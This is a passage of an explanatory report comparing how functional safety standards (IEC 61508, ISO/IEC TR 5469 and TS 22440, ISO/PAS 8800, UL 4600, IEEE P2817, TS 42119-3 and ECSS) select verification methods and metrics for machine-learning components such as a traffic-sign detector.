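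Engineers calculate these probabilities only for random hardware failures. For software, IEC lists techniques and rates each at every level as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), neutral (–) or not recommended (NR). A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, should justify the choice and agree the justification with the assessor. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's new software part, keeps this selection guide as a normative annex.

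The next table shows five ratings from the current edition, published in 2010. The last column summarises how ISO/IEC interprets each technique for AI in the technical report TR 5469.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR | IEC is reviewing this entry |
| Probabilistic testing of software modules | – | R | R | R | Applicable |
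| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR | Possible for parts, hardly for a whole application |
| Tests that reach every branch of the code | R | R | HR | HR | Applicable to the model's code, but less informative |
| Worst-case execution time analysis | R | R | R | R | Applicable |

The ratings suit ordinary software better than a trained network. IEC highly recommends branch coverage at SIL 3 and 4, although a single image can exercise all the code of a typical network. Probabilistic testing is the technique that can measure how often a network fails, but IEC highly recommends it only at SIL 4, and only for the final safety validation. According to ISO/IEC, probabilistic testing of AI involves a target probability, a test set for measuring the actual probability, and a systematic specification of that set. For the sign detector, the target probability is the limit Pai derived, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

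ISO/IEC's interpretations are sometimes doubtful. For example, its report calls stateless design, in which a program avoids depending on earlier events, inappropriate for AI. But a frozen image classifier is stateless, because it treats every image separately.

### The entry on artificial intelligence

The entry on AI covers AI that predicts or corrects faults in a running system, not networks that recognise people or signs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) attributes the poor rating to dynamic reconfiguration, meaning that the system changes itself during operation. A network with frozen weights does not change itself in this way.

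However, removing the entry would not make a network easy to certify. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current functional safety standards also rule out safety requirements that a component meets only with some probability, as learned components do. They also point out that developers have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because nobody can trace which behaviour has changed.

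They propose five ways to bring a learned component closer to the standards:

- add a conventional monitor that detects danger and puts the system in a safe state
- use three or more different networks
- assess the development process
- measure the rate of dangerous failures
- rely on a record of earlier use

With a sufficiently independent monitor, the developer can treat the network as unrelated to safety and build the monitor to the network's original integrity level. This could work for a warehouse robot if a laser scanner stops the motor whenever anything comes too close. It would not work for the sign detector, because the monitor would have to recognise signs itself to detect that the network had missed one.

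Redundant networks have a similar weakness. If three networks each miss one sign in 100, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same sign one time in a million. If glare makes all three miss the sign on one approach in 1,000, that rate is at least 1,000 times higher. Egawa and Mariani therefore list ways to make redundant components differ, such as using separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. These measures make shared failures less likely, but the developer still has to test how often they occur.

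### Sorting uses and technologies into classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends methods only after considering how the system uses AI, which it expresses as a usage level, and how far existing safety standards can deal with the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that stops a robot |
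| A2 | Part of such a system, but cannot make automated decisions | Diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that helps to design a stopping function |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often a safety system has to act |
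| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | AI confined to its own isolated part of the computer |

The answer to the second question is a technology class:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
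- **Class III:** no such set of methods is known.

One component can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic are in class I, because engineers can review them like other code. The trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer chose by hand can be in class I even though it counts as AI.

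Together, the two answers determine how far the usual methods apply. For class I, developers can follow existing standards at every usage level. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in 2024, so only level D has known requirements. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

For class II, the table in the report has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", at all five levels from A1 to C. The developer has to establish what that set is for each level, so the usage level makes less difference than you would expect from the scheme. The level can also be hard to decide. If a factory truck has a version of the sign detector that only alerts the driver, the level could be A2, because the driver makes the decision, or C, because the alert only adds to the driver's watchfulness.

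### From a class to a metric

ISO/IEC derives the requirements for class II in steps. Developers divide the system's work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. For each stage, they select desirable properties, such as robustness, and turn these into specific questions. They then choose methods to answer them and set acceptance criteria.

One of the report's examples is a warehouse robot that carries materials. Cameras send images to a network that estimates the distance of everything in view. Conventional software converts the distances into a three-dimensional scene and stops the motor if something is too close. Existing standards cover the conventional parts, so only the network and its output need the new procedure.

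ISO/IEC lists three questions for checking whether developers can verify the network: what counts as a correct output, what range of inputs to evaluate and when verification is complete. It suggests measuring performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the entire dataset, and deciding in advance when to stop testing, but it gives no numerical limits.

Measuring sequences is probably the most useful of these for safety. A network could estimate 99 per cent of pixels correctly while the other 1 per cent cover a person's legs, and if those same pixels are wrong in every image, the robot may not stop. The share of approaches on which the robot fails to stop in time would reveal this, just as the share of unconfirmed signs did for the braking aid.

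The report puts this network and the camera network of an automated car in class II because methods are available for each desirable property, not because those methods have shown either network to be safe. Some methods exist for almost any property, so a developer could use the same reasoning to keep most networks out of class III. An assessor should therefore ask for results before accepting the classification.

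ISO/IEC also advises developers to consider a metric's confidence level, because the amount of data limits how far anyone can trust the metric. It recommends using several metrics, for example by counting safety-related errors separately, because a single metric condenses information and can hide safety problems. It also advises developers to check in operation whether performance still meets its targets.

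An annex, based largely on an earlier guideline, matches the coverage of test data to the strictness of the requirement. For low-level requirements, developers include some data for each major risk factor. For middle-level requirements, they generally cover every pair of relevant conditions. For high-level requirements, they set a coverage standard for each risk, such as covering every group of three conditions. If light, weather, distance, wear on the sign and dirt on the lens each have four possible values, covering every pair takes at least 16 images, every group of three at least 64, and every full combination 1,024. But one image per combination shows only that the developer tested it, and can't show how often the detector fails under those conditions.

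### From technical report to requirements

ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440, a technical specification that will succeed TR 5469 and contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of AI experts from one committee and functional safety experts from another. The TS 22440 series keeps the scope of TR 5469, which covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions.

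The new edition of IEC 61508 will depend on this series. In the draft scope that BSI published, the standard applies directly to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The classes would then determine which rules a developer must follow, whereas in TR 5469 they are only an example of a classification scheme.

Voting on the first part of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples for TS 22440, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April. Developers of a class II component may therefore have the new IEC 61508 before they have all the guidance it relies on.

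IEC has also clarified the requirements for formal methods throughout the software life cycle, according to its list of changes. The clarification should help developers of small networks with few inputs more than developers of camera-based systems, for the reasons the verification competitions showed.

### Leaving the choice to an argument

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to ISO, it describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains. It is mainly about machine learning but does not focus on the details of any particular method, such as deep neural networks. Someone developing a neural network that processes camera images therefore still has to work out which metrics support the claim.

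UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also requires an argument, in the form of a safety case. It specifies what the case must address, but not how to prove each point. The assessor checks how thorough the case is, and according to the preface, conformity does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

The standard links metrics to the argument through safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a metric with a threshold, and crossing the threshold shows that a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose a carmaker claims that its car detects at least 9,999 in 10,000 pedestrians in time. In 200,000 encounters, the car should miss no more than about 20. If the records show 35 misses, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a car that just met the limit would miss 35 or more only about 0.15 per cent of the time. The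 carmaker has to act even if none of the 35 pedestrians was hurt.

The carmaker must also justify the threshold itself. TR 5469 states that acceptance criteria should agree with principles of acceptable risk that do not depend on the technology, and names four:

- **ALARP:** reduce the risk until reducing it further would take disproportionate effort.
- **GAMAB:** be at least as safe as comparable existing systems.
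- **MEM:** add only a small amount to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Engineers usually set this at 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.
- **PRB (positive risk balance):** cause less harm overall than the system would prevent.

These principles can give different thresholds for the same detector. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of such cars 1,000 times a year, and one missed detection in 1,000 is fatal. MEM then allows 10⁻⁵ misses per crossing. If existing cars miss one pedestrian in 20,000, GAMAB allows 5 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 50,000 would therefore pass under GAMAB but fail under MEM. ALARP could require fewer misses than either if a better camera costs little. Under PRB, the carmaker could offset missed pedestrians against other accidents that the car avoids.

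Unlike a pass mark, an argument makes this choice visible. But it also gives the developer more freedom to choose a favourable principle, and the assessor needs enough expertise to notice what the argument leaves out. The ADIMA team's experience suggests that writing the argument is still worthwhile, because doing so exposed weaknesses that checking EASA's objectives had not.

### Fitting the process to the available resources

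The documents discussed so far begin with the risk or the technology. IEEE's draft *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems* (P2817) gives more weight to the techniques the developer has available. It offers templates for a verification process, each based on a different set of techniques, and outlines criteria for choosing one. It covers every level of a system, from basic components to the parts that learn or make decisions, and includes checks on training data.

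Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) explain in *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* that developers adapt the verification process to their needs, resources and system requirements, as well as to the system's complexity and the uncertainty of its surroundings. A team with 15,000 recordings but no access to the model's weights might rely mainly on testing, while a team with the weights of a small collision-avoidance network could rely mainly on formal proof. A delivery robot would probably need more simulation and monitoring in operation than a warehouse robot, because a busy pavement is less predictable than a fenced warehouse.

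Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* in June that the draft was nearing completion after six years. Arab and colleagues expected IEEE to publish it in 2026, but IEEE still lists it as an active project.

A process that fits a developer's resources can still be inadequate. With 500 recorded approaches and no misses, a developer can show only that a detector misses fewer than about 0.6 per cent of signs, which is 30 times the braking aid's limit. After choosing a template, the developer has to compare the evidence with the safety objective, and collect more data or change the system if the evidence falls short. An IEEE guide only suggests good practice, so it does not require the developer to do this.

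ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of TS 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. It recommends choosing between formal methods by soundness, completeness and scalability, since a precise method may be unable to handle a large network. It also recommends simulation for physical systems such as vehicles and surgical robots, partly because a simulator can treat the AI as a black box when some components are unavailable.

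The draft also lists expertise as a constraint. It arranges methods on a scale from conventional testing to theorem proving, and the more thorough ones generally require more expertise. A company might have the model weights, the computers and enough time, but nobody who can write a correct formal specification.

If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, ISO/IEC suggests tightening the conditions on the inputs, the outputs or both until the solver reaches an answer. Tighter input conditions make the proof cover fewer inputs, so a developer who set out to prove that a network withstands a 20 per cent change in brightness might end up proving it for only 2 per cent. The assessor should therefore see both the original property and the final one.

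ISO/IEC sent the draft back to its committee in October 2025. A second version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went on sale in 2026.

### A rule of thumb from the space sector

ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024. European space agencies have no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project defines its own. The handbook offers guidelines for every level of software criticality except category A, the most severe.

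Unlike most of the documents above, ECSS gives numerical thresholds for a metric. As a rule of thumb, it recommends that developers aim for an F1 score above 0.9 and discard models that score below 0.8. It adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application, how critical the model is and its context.

The handbook also recommends a safety cage, in which other processes run in parallel with the model and keep the system out of dangerous states. For example, a model might generate commands to turn a satellite, while conventional software blocks any that would point a sensitive instrument at the sun. This check doesn't depend on how the model produced the command. But the cage has to finish its check before the satellite carries out the command, so execution time limits what the cage can do.

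### Whether standards should prescribe metrics

The main argument for prescribed metrics is that they make results comparable. If one supplier reports a recall of 95 per cent in clear weather and another reports an F1 score of 0.92 in mixed weather, a buyer can't tell which detector misses fewer people. A common metric, measured on the same kind of data, would let the buyer compare them. Developers would also know in advance what they have to achieve.

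People who build safety-related systems have asked for more definite guidance. In 2020, Morikawa, of a Japanese engineering company, and Matsubara complained that no published document set concrete requirements for learned components under functional safety standards. Luettig and colleagues, who developed ADIMA, made a similar criticism of EASA's concept paper. Both groups want more than a list of objectives, though neither calls for one metric for every product.

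CSET, by contrast, opposes a single specification or test for reliability, because a model's result on one metric often poorly predicts its results on others. The draft of TS 42119-3 likewise does not specify one approach for all AI systems.

Prescribed choices can also become obsolete. IEC's entry on AI appeared in the 1998 edition and remains in the current one, although it describes systems very different from those developers now want to certify. Verification methods also change quickly. If a 2017 standard had dismissed formal methods for the ACAS Xu networks as too slow, it would now exclude some of the best evidence available.

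A fixed metric also gives developers a reason to improve the number instead of the product. Suppose a standard required an F1 score above 0.9 for the sign detector. A network with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.85 and fails. Its developer could make it report a sign only when it is more confident, which might raise precision to 0.99 and lower recall to 0.84. The network would then score 0.91 and pass. But under the 6-of-12 rule with independent images, the chance of missing a sign would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, to 10⁻³, five times the limit.

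This objection applies more strongly to general metrics such as F1 than to metrics derived from a safety objective. A developer who reduces the share of unconfirmed signs makes the aid better at its task, if the test data represent real use and a separate metric limits false alerts. Standards could therefore prescribe how to derive and report a metric without prescribing the metric itself. Most results would be easier to compare if every report included the number of independent tests, the confidence interval and the operational profile. ISO's draft robustness standard partly takes this approach, since it fixes the form of several pass-or-fail rules but leaves the thresholds to developers.

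The table compares the documents. "Information" means the information available, "computing" means the computation needed for verification, and "time" means the execution time in operation. Criteria marked as implied are inferred from each document's recommendations.

| Document | Who chooses | What is fixed | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Developer, who agrees departures with the assessor | Techniques and their ratings at each integrity level | Time stated; information and computing implied |
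| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Developer | An example scheme of usage levels and classes | Information and time stated; computing implied |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Developer | Additional requirements for class II | Not settled |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer, through a safety argument | Safety-related properties to consider | Information implied, because each claim needs evidence |
| UL 4600 | Developer, whose safety case an assessor reviews | Topics that the safety case must address | Information implied, for the same reason |
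| IEEE P2817 (draft) | Developer | Templates and criteria for selecting one | Available resources stated; information and computing implied |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (draft) | Developer | No single approach; guidance on each type of method | Information and computing stated |
| ECSS handbook | Each space project | Nothing binding; a rule of thumb for F1 | Time implied by the safety cage |
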